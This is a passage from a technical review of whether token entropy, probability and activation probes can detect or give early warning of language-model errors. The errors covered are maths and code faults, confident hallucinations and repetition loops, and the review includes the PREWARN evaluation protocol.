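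A signal can also appear to measure uncertainty when it mostly measures length. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, the number of hedging words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" predicted Qwen3-8B's errors with an AUROC of 0.807. Longer responses can contain more of these words. After the researchers removed the part of the count that length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing.

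*U-Space* (2026) tests the effect of length by taking an answer that a model gave without any reasoning and inserting longer and longer sequences of irrelevant counting before it. The answer stayed the same, but some uncertainty scores rose and others fell, depending on how they combined the tokens. Simple arithmetic can produce this effect. If five answer tokens have 1 bit of entropy each and the padding adds 95 tokens with 0.01 bits each, total entropy rises from 5 bits to 5.95 while the mean falls from 1 bit to 0.06.

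Length could also have affected the within-problem comparison on MATH500. Ding and colleagues pooled all the tokens from the wrong solutions to a problem, so one solution of 3,072 tokens, the generation limit, counted as much as six of 512. Of the 10,000 solutions, 248 reached that limit. A few long, muddled solutions could dominate the average. The AUROC doesn't have this problem because it gives every solution equal weight.

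The strength of the link between response length and error varies by model. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that wrong responses tended to be longer for nearly every model tested, even well below the maximum length. But *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), which sorts each model's MATH-500 responses into ten groups by length, found that the pattern differed widely between models. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93.3% in its best groups to 44.4% in the group with the longest responses. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell less, and Qwen3's was nearly flat.

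Length is a reasonable signal for choosing which finished solutions to review, and it is trivial to compute. But it doesn't identify which line is wrong, and a live monitor can't use it because the final length is unknown until the response ends. To show that entropy adds information beyond length, researchers would need to compare right and wrong solutions of similar length to the same problem.

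### Marking the wrong tokens

In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained small versions of Qwen3, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to estimate the probability that each token in a maths solution was wrong. The training set contained about 49,000 solutions written by GPT-4o-mini, in which four other models had marked the passages they judged wrong. GPT-5 and o3 marked the solutions in the test set.

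On four mathematical benchmarks, the 8B detector had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 for tokens in incorrect solutions. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on MATH-500 was 0.65. It flagged only 1.3% of tokens in correct solutions. F1 varied little with solution length. Across seven benchmarks, it averaged 0.61 for solutions under 500 tokens, 0.64 for those of 500 to 1,000 tokens, and 0.64 for longer ones.

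Scoring whole steps was much less precise than the team's detector. For comparison, the team used a 72-billion-parameter model trained to judge each step of a solution, and gave every token the score of its step. This method had an F1 of only 0.35 on MATH-500, partly because a single wrong number can cause the correct tokens in the same step to be flagged too.

The labels are less certain than an answer key. They combine marks from GPT-5 and o3, yet measured against them on MATH-500, GPT-5's own marks had an F1 of 0.87 and o3's had 0.82, so the two models must often have disagreed about which tokens were wrong. Human raters, assisted by another AI model, gave the combined labels an average of 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics and science. But the raters' guidelines were inconsistent about errors caused by an earlier mistake. Under one rule, raters had to mark such errors separately, while under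 another they had to do so only if the later step added a new mistake. A study of early warning would need a clear rule for these errors.

Min and colleagues showed that a trained detector can locate many mathematical errors. They did not test entropy or token probability, so their results do not show how well the writing model's own uncertainty would predict these errors.

### Locating faults in code

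In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write programs for four sets of problems. When a program failed its tests, two stronger models looked for the smallest change that would make it pass. The tokens that had to change counted as wrong. In one program, the only wrong token was ">=". The final data contained 1,368 programs by GPT-4o (about 152,000 tokens) and 1,355 by Qwen (about 120,000 tokens).

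Gros and Devanbu scored each line by its least probable token. The AUROC for finding faulty lines was 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.55 for Qwen. For single tokens, the AUROCs were 0.61 and 0.52. Probes trained on the internal activations of small Qwen models did much better on lines, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

The probes lost much of this advantage on unfamiliar problems. The following AUROCs are for faulty lines, using a probe on a 0.5-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained only on the other three sets:

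| Problem set | GPT-4o, token probability | GPT-4o, probe | Qwen, token probability | Qwen, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| MBPP+ | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| RepoCod | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

On RepoCod, which uses tasks from real software projects, the probe was only slightly better than token probability. The gap was larger in the combined test, possibly because GPT-4o passed 85% of the HumanEval+ problems but only 24% of those in RepoCod. A probe that had seen both sets could do well partly by recognising which kind of problem a line came from.

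Several features of the test help explain why token probability did poorly. Both models wrote at a temperature of 0, so their errors were tokens they had ranked first. Some faults consist of missing code, which has no probability to measure. Gros and Devanbu assigned these faults to the token after the gap, which may be easy to predict. Many repairs were also large. When a model repaired one of GPT-4o's programs, it replaced an average of 39% of the tokens, and some of those may have been harmless.

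*Enhancing Automated Program Repair via Faulty Token Localization and Quality-Aware Patch Refinement* (2025) describes a study of code completion in which highly uncertain tokens were significantly more likely to be wrong. This is compatible with the low AUROCs that Gros and Devanbu found. For example, if 4% of uncertain tokens and 2% of confident ones were wrong, an uncertain token would be twice as likely to be wrong, but most errors would still be among the confident tokens if those were much more common.

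*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes another approach, which first picks out suspicious programs and then looks for the faulty lines within them. Its probes ranked faulty lines better than random scores did, but the test used only programs already known to be wrong. In practice, the first stage would also flag some correct programs, causing false alarms.

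*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) compares ways to score whole programs written by five models in order to predict errors. Averaging the five highest token entropies gave a mean AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.56 for averaging over all tokens. In mathematics, by contrast, the overall mean did better than the peak. The paper's explanation for the code result is that a single wrong operator can break a program, but its entropy has little effect on an average over hundreds of predictable tokens. Program length may also contribute, since peak scores tend to rise with length and the study did not compare its scores with length alone. Results also varied widely between problem sets. For Qwen3-14B, the five-token score had an AUROC of 0.81 on introductory programming problems and 0.57 on MBPP.

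### Errors in transcribed formulas

A model has less freedom in transcription because the scanned page determines nearly every symbol. Kaltchenko tested his sliding window on 36 images, made from 12 pages of mathematics at three resolutions each. The transcripts were 200 to 600 tokens long, and in each the program highlighted the three ten-token windows with the highest average entropy. Three graduate students then compared the transcripts with the original pages and marked the errors.

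Kaltchenko reports that the vast majority of errors were in high-entropy regions. Typical examples were minus signs that looked like tildes, unmatched braces, Greek letters read as Latin ones and missing subscripts. Blurred images produced more high-entropy windows, and raising the resolution from 72 to 300 dots per inch usually reduced their number by at least 80%.

The study gives no precision or recall, and its design probably made the method look better than it was. The students could see the highlighted windows while looking for errors. They often skipped the low-entropy text and concentrated on 10% to 15% of the tokens, so they could have missed errors that the model made confidently. The program also highlighted three windows on every page, even if the transcript was perfect. Some of these false alarms were on punctuation near formulas.

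### Does it help to have fewer right answers?

Entropy should be more informative about errors in tasks with fewer right answers. When only one token is correct, probability spread over several tokens probably reflects uncertainty about the facts, whereas in a story it may only reflect that many details are open.

Mean entropy was 112% higher in wrong maths solutions, compared with 12% and 19% in the contradictory story passages that Li and colleagues studied. This gap can't be attributed to the type of task, because the maths figure compares whole solutions with one another, while the story figures compare short passages with the full text. The models and sampling settings also differed.

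The results for code are less favourable. Token probability located Qwen's faulty lines with an AUROC of only 0.55, about the same as surprisal and entropy achieved for false details in biographies written by ChatGPT. Although a program either passes its tests or fails them, many different programs can pass the same tests, which may explain the weak result.

How well entropy predicts errors probably depends on how many tokens would be acceptable at each position. *Code Is More Than Text* offers some evidence by separating a program's instructions from its comments, which explain the code in ordinary language and don't affect how it runs. For Qwen3-14B, the five-token entropy score had an AUROC of 0.716 on the instructions and 0.375 on the comments. An AUROC below 0.5 means that programs with more uncertain comments were more likely to be correct. Scoring all tokens together gave a slightly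 higher AUROC of 0.728, so the comments still added some useful information.

A model may be confident in a wrong answer even when a question has a single right one. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) describes an experiment that interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B at several points in their reasoning on maths problems and sampled eight final answers each time. The answers became more alike as the reasoning went on, and by the end they were about as consistent when the final answer was wrong as when it was right.

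A more direct test would measure the AUROC of entropy at positions where the earlier text allows only one correct token, such as the result of a sum after an equals sign, and compare it with the AUROC at more open choices in the same solutions. Using the same solutions would hold the model, topic and sampling settings constant.

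## Confident errors and harmless uncertainty

An alarm based on uncertainty can miss errors that the model writes with high probability, and it can flag correct text that the model could have continued in several ways. Much of the research on these failures uses short questions, because a researcher can ask the same question many times and check whether the answers agree.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

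Some confident errors come from the training data. If enough of a model's training text calls Sydney the capital of Australia, the model might give "Sydney" as high a probability as it gives to correct answers.

Models also make confident errors on questions they usually get right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for these errors in Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They kept only trivia questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. When they added a short introduction before the same questions, such as a child's request for help with a school project, the models answered some of them incorrectly.

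The team measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were on the confident side, so an alarm at that threshold would have missed them. Many correct answers were on the uncertain side, even though the model had answered all these questions correctly before.

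For Llama on one set of questions, the confident errors under two different introductions overlapped by 27%, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen errors, so chance does not explain these errors. The 10% to 40% range applies only to errors that the introductions caused. It leaves out misconceptions like the one about Sydney, because the team kept only questions the model could answer.

### When the right answer was also probable

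In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) measured how much probability models gave to the right answer when writing a wrong one. They asked nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models 3,000 short questions each. At the first token of each answer, they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin an accepted version of the right answer. They called a wrong answer a "commitment failure" if this total was at least 0.2.

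Commitment failures made up 16% of errors in the smallest models of both families, 41% in Qwen2.5-72B and 47% in Llama-3.1-70B. Their number also rose with model size. The 70B Llama model made fewer errors overall than the 1B model (1,659 compared with 2,559) but had almost twice as many commitment failures (780 compared with 401).

These figures probably overstate how often the model favoured the right answer. In about 80% of the failures, the first token was correct and the answer went wrong later. If the right answer is "Adam Smith" and the model writes "Adam Levine", the method counts all the probability of "Adam" towards "Adam Smith", although much of it may have belonged to "Adam Levine". Failures in which the first token was already wrong made up only 3% to 10% of errors.

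The "Adam" problem also affects alarms that score only the first token, and it may have inflated some of the certainty scores that Simhi and colleagues measured. Later tokens can be more informative. When an answer went wrong at its second token, entropy there was higher than in answers whose second token still matched the right answer, by a median of 1.29 standard deviations across 18 models.

Yeom and colleagues also asked Qwen3.5-9B to answer 500 questions in complete sentences. Entropy peaked at the start of the answer itself (a person's name, for example), whether the answer was right or wrong. It was higher on average in wrong responses, but the two groups overlapped heavily. The probability of the written token had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.62. Entropy also didn't reliably show where the answer began, since the answer's first token had the highest entropy in the sentence in only 20%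 of responses.

### Text that follows from an earlier mistake

Once a mistake is in the text, the tokens after it can be easy to predict, as they are in repetition loops. If a model has wrongly written that 12 boxes of 8 pens hold 86 pens, then "86 − 20 = 66" is correct arithmetic, and the model may give "66" a probability close to 1. An alarm that missed the 86 would be unlikely to flag the 66.

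Goel and colleagues tested this with 1,400 worked solutions to 500 multi-step arithmetic problems. Some solutions were clean, and others contained a planted error, such as a misplaced decimal point or a wrong unit. Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters continued from these solutions, and the team checked whether uncertainty in the continuation revealed that the earlier text contained an error.

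The best token signal for each model had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.69. Highest entropy scored exactly 0.500 for both Llama models, which suggests that it may not have varied and so wasn't a real test. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, highest entropy scored 0.308, so the model was usually less uncertain after a planted error than after correct text.

The models' internal activations contained much more information. Probes of these activations detected the planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 but could not predict whether the final answer would be wrong (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53).

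Two features of the test may have made the token signals look worse. The researchers wrote the errors, so the signals could not show a model's uncertainty as it made one. The models also got only 13% to 31% of the clean problems right, so many of the "clean" continuations must have contained mistakes.

### Four kinds of error

Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, sorts errors by two measurements: how confident the model is in its answer, and whether it gives the same answer when asked again. The name comes from the initials of the four resulting types. The examples below are invented, and the shares come from 205 wrong answers that Llama-3-8B gave to 500 trivia questions:

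| Type | Confidence | Repeated answers | Example | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | High | Differ | Names a different architect each time, with most tokens in each name almost certain | 11% |
| Entrenched | High | Agree | Always says that Sydney is Australia's capital | 17% |
| Confabulation | Low | Differ | Gives a minor poet's birth year as 1871, then 1884, then 1869 | 58% |
| Knotted | Low | Agree | Always says 1871, but with low probability | 14% |

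A confidence signal can catch Confabulation and Knotted errors, which make up 72% of the total. Comparing repeated answers can catch Confabulation and Drift errors, which make up 69%. Neither method can catch Entrenched errors. Chauhan argues that catching these requires a separate model as a judge, preferably one with different training data, because a judge that learned the same misconception would approve the answer.

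At the threshold that gave the 72%, the confidence signal also wrongly flagged 64 of the 295 correct answers, or 22%. The signal was the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was true, rather than raw token probability, and it had an AUROC of 0.79 on these questions. The probability of the whole answer reached only 0.68, and that of its least probable token 0.66, so the usual token signals would probably catch fewer errors at the same false-alarm rate.

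An error's type also depends on how the signal combines tokens. Suppose a model gets an architect's name wrong, and the name has five tokens, the first with a probability of 0.3 and the others with 0.99. The average is 0.85, which suggests confidence, but the model will often write a different name if run again. The error counts as Drift if the signal is the average probability and as Confabulation if it is the lowest.

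The mix of types also depends on the questions. Chauhan gave three models 500 questions that have no known answer and counted a response as correct only if it expressed uncertainty. Between 88% and 93% of the responses were incorrect. For Llama-3-8B, 62% of all responses were both confident and consistent. The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were about 72% and 71%, but the agreement measure gave every response from these two models the same score, so they reflect only confidence. None of the 15 signals tested on GPT-4o had an AUROC above 0.53.

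### Several ways to write one answer

Uncertainty is harmless when the likely continuations are all acceptable. Suppose someone asks for the capital of France, and the model may answer "Paris" or "The capital, Paris". Its probabilities for the first token might be as follows, compared with those of a model that really is unsure:

| | First token | Entropy over tokens | Entropy over answers |
|---|---|---|---|
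| Unsure of the wording | "Paris" 0.50, "The" 0.48, "Lyon" 0.02 | 1.12 bits | 0.14 bits |
| Unsure of the answer | "Paris" 0.50, "Lyon" 0.48, "Nice" 0.02 | 1.12 bits | 1.12 bits |

The two rows have the same token entropy, and "Paris" has the same surprisal in both. But in the first row, "The" almost always leads to "The capital, Paris", so 98% of the probability is on the right answer. The last column shows the entropy after adding up the probabilities of tokens that lead to the same answer.

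A model can make an error when its probability is split among several wordings of the right answer. In an example from Yeom and colleagues, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, which has several accepted names. The model gave a probability of 0.24 to "Saint", 0.12 to "St" and 0.13 to "C", the start of another name. Including rarer forms, the right answer had a total probability of 0.50. But the most probable single token was "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, at 0.31. A system that always picks the most probable token would therefore choose the wrong answer.

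Free choices, such as those at forking tokens in mathematics, also raise entropy. If 200 surnames are equally suitable for a new character in a story, the entropy is 7.6 bits.

Unfamiliar names are a harder case because the uncertainty is real even when the answer is right. A model might correctly name an obscure chemist with a probability of 0.3 and divide the remaining probability among dozens of similar names. Flagging the name for a check would be reasonable, but the flag would still count as a false alarm.

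### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy tries to remove the uncertainty that comes only from wording. The system asks the model the same question several times and groups answers with the same meaning. To compare two answers, a small language-inference model checks whether each implies the other. The score is the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of group c, which can be estimated from its share of the samples. If ten samples consist of six "Paris", three "The capital, Paris" and one "Lyon", treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.30 bits. Grouping the first two gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and a semantic entropy of 0.47 bits.

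The main drawback of repeated sampling is the extra text the model must write. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 extra samples per question. Comparing every pair of the 16 answers in both directions takes 240 checks, although a program can skip many of these by comparing each new answer with only one member of each group of matching answers. In a long answer, every detail needs its own samples. With 50 details and ten continuations for each, as in the tests by Obeso and colleagues, the model would write 500 extra passages.

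Grouping samples by meaning does not help with free choices, because 200 different surnames have 200 different meanings. It also can't detect an error that the model repeats. If all ten samples wrongly answer "Sydney", there is one group and the semantic entropy is zero.

Tan and colleagues measured the effect of repeated errors on four models. They called an error "self-consistent" if all 15 extra samples had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. These are the AUROCs on SciQ, a set of science questions:

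| Model | Semantic entropy, varying errors | Semantic entropy, repeated errors | Token probability, varying errors | Token probability, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the repeated errors, because the researchers chose errors on which all the samples agreed, and full agreement gives the lowest possible score. Token probability played no part in the selection, so its results are more informative. It did better than semantic entropy on the repeated errors for three of the four models, but even its best result was only slightly better than guessing.

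Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. If the pattern holds for newer models, a growing share of their errors will be ones that neither method detects well.

A second model can help detect repeated errors because different models tend to repeat different ones. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. When Tan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B's answers to Qwen2.5-14B and added a probe on Qwen2.5-14B's activations, the AUROC for repeated errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

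### How later training changes confidence

Instruction tuning tends to make models more confident, including when they are wrong. Simhi and colleagues found that about 20% of the errors they studied in the original Mistral model had a probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

Yeom and colleagues found that this effect grows with model size in tuned models. They looked at answers that began with a wrong token even though the right answer had a probability of at least 0.2. The wrong token's average probability rose from 0.31 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.57 at 72 billion in tuned Qwen models, and from 0.33 at 1 billion to 0.49 at 70 billion in tuned Llama models. It stayed near 0.3 at all sizes in models that had only been pretrained, so size alone doesn't explain the increase.

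Reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely, is another reason to expect overconfidence. Suppose three answers have a 40%, 30% and 30% chance of being right. In pretraining, the average loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which have an entropy of 1.57 bits. If reinforcement learning then gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, choosing answers with those probabilities gives an average reward of 0.34, but always choosing the first gives 0.40. The reward therefore favours an entropy of zero, even though the model would be wrong 60% of the time. Training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits this effect.

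Evidence from real models supports the same conclusion. Yeom and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which found that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that later training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, made it much less so. They also cite Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), who found that training models to follow human preferences made them overconfident and their answers less varied. Comparisons between pretrained and finished models don't show how much each stage of later training contributes.

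A warning signal can still work on an overconfident model. GPT-4o has been through extensive later training, yet Chauhan found that its average token entropy had an AUROC of 0.80 on questions about people, places and other entities. On general trivia, the AUROC was only 0.61.

### Do models mostly err when they are unsure?

Li and colleagues concluded from their stories that models err more often when they are uncertain. Many detection methods depend on the same idea. Other researchers argue that confident errors matter most. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) go further in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* and propose that only confident errors should count as hallucinations. A reader who sees "I'm not sure, but maybe 1871" has a reason to check the date, whereas a plain "1871" gives no warning.

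One study examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. The study also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "confident". Kim and colleagues call an answer confident if its wording expresses no doubt, whereas Chauhan's classification is based on a probability. A model that assigns equal probability to a dozen years, picks 1871 and states it plainly is confident in the first sense but uncertain in the second. Most hallucinations could therefore be worded confidently even if most also have high entropy.

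An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that language models are often uncertain even when they state an error plainly. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions in many wordings. When the instructions asked only for an answer, the models never corrected or expressed doubt about 36% of their errors. When the team added an instruction that allowed "I don't know", that share fell to 4%, and the share with some expression of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%.

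The remaining 4% were harder to detect. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed an average of 50% of them, compared with 36% of the errors that some rewording corrected and 31% of the errors with expressed uncertainty. Results varied widely between detectors, so the averages are only a rough guide.

The choice of definition had little effect on the overall detection rate in this experiment. With each group's average weighted by its share of errors, the detectors caught about 65% of all errors, or about 63% when the group with expressed uncertainty is excluded. The labels don't fully match the proposed definition. If a model plainly answers "1871" to the original question but says "I don't know" to one rewording, the error counts as expressed uncertainty, even though the user would have seen only the plain answer.

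Chauhan's trivia results support both sides of the dispute. Most of Llama-3-8B's errors came with low confidence, so an alarm could find them. But removing every answer the alarm flagged would leave 289 answers, of which 58, or one in five, would be wrong. Entrenched errors would make up 60% of those wrong answers, compared with 17% of the wrong answers before the removal.

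## Testing whether the alarm comes before the error

Uncertainty can distinguish errors from correct text but still appear too late to prevent them. A test for early warning therefore has to compare where each error begins with where the alarm occurs. The most thorough test of this kind concerns repetition loops. Research on unsupported claims in document-based answers has measured how quickly detectors react after a false passage begins.

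### How a high AUROC can hide a late alarm

De Negri and colleagues studied responses in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the length limit, which they set at 4,096 tokens. To compute AUROC for whole responses, they scored each response by its highest-scoring token, wherever that token was. One rule they tested gives a score of 1 to the last token of any response that reaches the limit and 0 to every other token. All the looping responses reached the limit and very few healthy ones did, so the rule had an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models. But it gives no early warning, because it goes off only after the loop has filled the rest of the response.

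Even random scores had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90. Looping responses are longer than most healthy ones, so they have more chances to contain a high score.

The team also changed the scores of three trained detectors in two ways, keeping the highest score in each response the same so that AUROC stayed the same. When they removed every score except the highest, the first alarm came before the loop in only 1% to 2% of the flagged responses. When they shuffled the scores within each response, it came before the loop in 95% or 96%. Neither version would be a usable monitor, but this large difference in timing had no effect on AUROC.

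Medicine has had the same problem. De Negri and colleagues cite an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals use to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 for those made before clinicians had ordered the first tests or treatment. The model may therefore have been reacting partly to the clinicians' own suspicions.

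### The PREWARN protocol

De Negri and colleagues propose a protocol called PREWARN, short for "pre-onset warning evaluation". It applies to any failure with an identifiable first token and works as follows:

1. Annotate the onset of every failure in a validation set and a separate test set.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate, such as false alarms on 5% of healthy responses. Set the threshold to the lowest value that stays within this limit on the validation set, and then leave it unchanged.
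3. Run the monitor on the test set and compare the position of each alarm with the onset.

In step 3, the protocol uses several measures:

- The detection rate is the share of failing responses that raise an alarm at any point.
- The early-warning rate is the share of those flagged responses in which the first alarm comes before the onset.
- The lead is the median of the first alarm's position minus the onset's position, so a negative lead means a warning.
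- Warning coverage is the share of tokens in the 256 positions before the onset that score above the threshold.

Suppose four responses each start to loop at token 1,000. The monitor raises its first alarm at tokens 850, 1,040 and 1,300 in three of them and misses the fourth. The detection rate is 75%. The median lead, calculated as the alarm position minus the start of the loop, is +40 tokens, which means the alarm came 40 tokens late. The early-warning rate counts only detected loops, so it is one in three, even though the monitor gave advance warning of only one loop in four. De Negri and colleagues therefore interpret the early-warning rate and the lead together with the detection rate.

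A monitor can raise its warning coverage by flagging a lot of text everywhere, so the protocol compares coverage with the share of tokens flagged before the 256-token window. It also compares the monitor's early-warning rate with that of random alarms, because some random alarms come before the onset by luck, especially when loops start late. The random alarms flag each token with a small fixed probability, chosen to match the monitor's false-alarm rate on healthy responses.

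### Loops in three open models

For each of 3,630 prompts, the team sampled ten responses from Apertus-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The prompts covered mathematics, programming, medical reasoning and instruction following. A response counted as a failure only if it was still repeating itself at the length limit.

Claude Sonnet 5 read every response that reached the limit and quoted the place where the loop began. Human reviewers checked these labels in the test data and agreed with 97% to 99% of the loops Claude identified, but they moved the onset in 8% of them for Llama, 13% for Mistral and 26% for Apertus. In ten Apertus responses, Claude had placed the onset 380 to 1,250 tokens too late. Without the corrections, an alarm deep inside one of those loops would have counted as an early warning.

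Since uncertainty falls during a loop, an entropy alarm has to trigger on unusually low values. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Circular Reasoning* that entropy in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model dropped towards zero as soon as a loop began. A few loops in the training data can be enough to make repetition self-reinforcing. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) shows this with a small artificial task in which a model moves through a graph. Only one training example in a thousand was an endless loop, but once the trained model started repeating itself, the probability of another repeat rose towards 1.

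De Negri and colleagues therefore inverted entropy:

score = 1 / (1 + average entropy of the last S tokens)

The score is close to 1 when the model has been confident for a while. They chose S separately for each model, and the best values were 256 or 512 tokens. Shorter windows hardly worked at all, because healthy responses also contain short stretches of almost zero entropy. These are the results on the test set, with a threshold that allowed false alarms on 5% of healthy validation responses:

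| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of loops | 116 | 284 | 315 |
| AUROC of entropy | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.993 |
| Loops flagged by entropy at any point | 100% | 84% | 97% |
| Early-warning rate of entropy | 11% | 12% | 8% |
| Early-warning rate of random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Median first entropy alarm | 536 tokens after onset | 964 tokens after onset | 496 tokens after onset |

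Entropy is therefore a good detector of loops on Apertus and Mistral, and a reasonable one on Llama, but it rarely gives early warning of them. The long window contributes to the delay, because average entropy can't fall far until repeated text fills much of the window. Average surprisal over a window gave early warning about as rarely, at rates of 13%, 10% and 5%.

Entropy gave early warning of about as many loops as random alarms did. Its early-warning rate looks worse than chance partly because the rate counts only flagged loops, and random alarms flagged just 29% to 35% of all loops. De Negri and colleagues mark every rate that covers fewer than 90% of the loops, including the one for entropy on Llama, and leave these rates out of their ranking. Multiplying the detection rate by the early-warning rate gives the share of all loops that had an early warning. For entropy, this share is 11%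 on Apertus, 10% on Llama and 7% on Mistral. For random alarms, it is 8%, 10% and 6%.

Warning coverage supports the same conclusion. Entropy flagged 2% to 3% of the 256 tokens before a loop, compared with 3% to 5% of earlier tokens. The share of flagged tokens should have risen if the model had been growing more confident as a loop approached.

### Could entropy rise before a loop?

The inverted score can't detect a rise in uncertainty before a loop, and we have some reason to expect one. Duan and colleagues distinguish loops of repeated digits, which tend to arise in long calculations, from loops of repeated statements, in which a reasoning model keeps retrying a problem it can't solve. They compared 50 responses that had statement loops with 50 that had no loop. Words such as "But" and "Wait", which often have high entropy, were most common just before the repetition started.

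This is indirect evidence, because Duan and colleagues counted words from a prepared list of typically uncertain tokens, which doesn't show that entropy was unusually high at those positions. The low warning coverage in the PREWARN test would also fit a rise in entropy before the loop. But the tokens before the window come mostly from responses that looped late, so the two groups of tokens may differ in other ways. Rerunning the protocol with uninverted entropy and a short window would directly test whether entropy rises before the loop.

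Duan and colleagues built an early predictor of loops from the model's hidden states instead of its entropy. De Negri and colleagues report that it caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the repetition started, typically more than 1,300 tokens ahead, but also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses. The tests used equal numbers of looping and normal responses. If only 3% of responses looped, as with Apertus, about 7% of the alarms would be correct.

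### Probes that do give a warning

De Negri and colleagues also trained linear probes on the models' internal activations. The training target switched from "healthy" to "failing" 256 tokens before the onset, to encourage early alarms. A "frozen" probe reads the model as it is. An "adapted" probe also uses small sets of extra trained weights, which require a second pass through part of the model. These were their early-warning rates:

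| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe, false alarms on 5% of healthy responses | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Adapted probe, false alarms on 5% | 72% | 58% | 39% |
| Frozen probe, false alarms on 1% | 43% | 18% | 8% |
| Frozen probe, new sources of prompts | 46% | 20% | 12% |

With the 5% limit, the probes flagged at least 99% of loops. The median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop began on Apertus and Llama, but after it began on Mistral. The Mistral probes flagged about the same share of tokens just before a loop as they did earlier, which suggests that Mistral's activations contain little sign of a loop until one begins.

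The last two rows show that the warnings are fragile. With the 1% limit, the frozen probes usually went off after the onset on every model. They were also usually late with the 5% limit when the prompts were programming contests and medical questions, which the probes had not seen in training. On these new prompts, the adapted Apertus probe warned before all 24 loops. The adapted Mistral probe warned before 73% of loops on average, but the result varied widely between training runs.

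Some of the success on Apertus and Llama may come from response length. Loops in these models usually began after a healthy response would have ended, so a probe could do well partly by tracking length. The study did not compare the probes with an alarm that always goes off at the same token number, chosen so that only 5% of healthy responses reach it. If that alarm also warned of most loops, the activations would explain less of the probes' success.

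AUROC was also a poor guide for choosing a probe. The team ranked 27 ways of training one for Apertus, first by AUROC on the validation data and then by warning coverage on the test data. The rank correlation was only 0.33, compared with 0.94 when they used warning coverage for both rankings.

The early-warning rates also depend on how the onset is defined. De Negri and colleagues place it at the first token of the first cycle, before any text has been repeated. If they had placed it at the first repeated token, every alarm would have come earlier relative to the onset, and more alarms would have counted as warnings.

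### Uncertainty at the first false token

Unlike loops, false claims may begin with uncertainty in the model's token predictions. Tests of this idea often use RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and descriptions that six language models wrote from source material. Human annotators marked the passages that contradict the source or are not supported by it. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) reports 15,090 training and 2,700 test examples in the collection.

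Snel and Oh, in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, recovered the probabilities for responses by four of these models, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. They compared hallucinated tokens with correct ones, separately for each position in a hallucinated span. Entropy and perplexity had AUROCs close to 0.8 on all four models for the first token of a span, but only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens, probably because the start of a false name or phrase makes the rest easy to predict.

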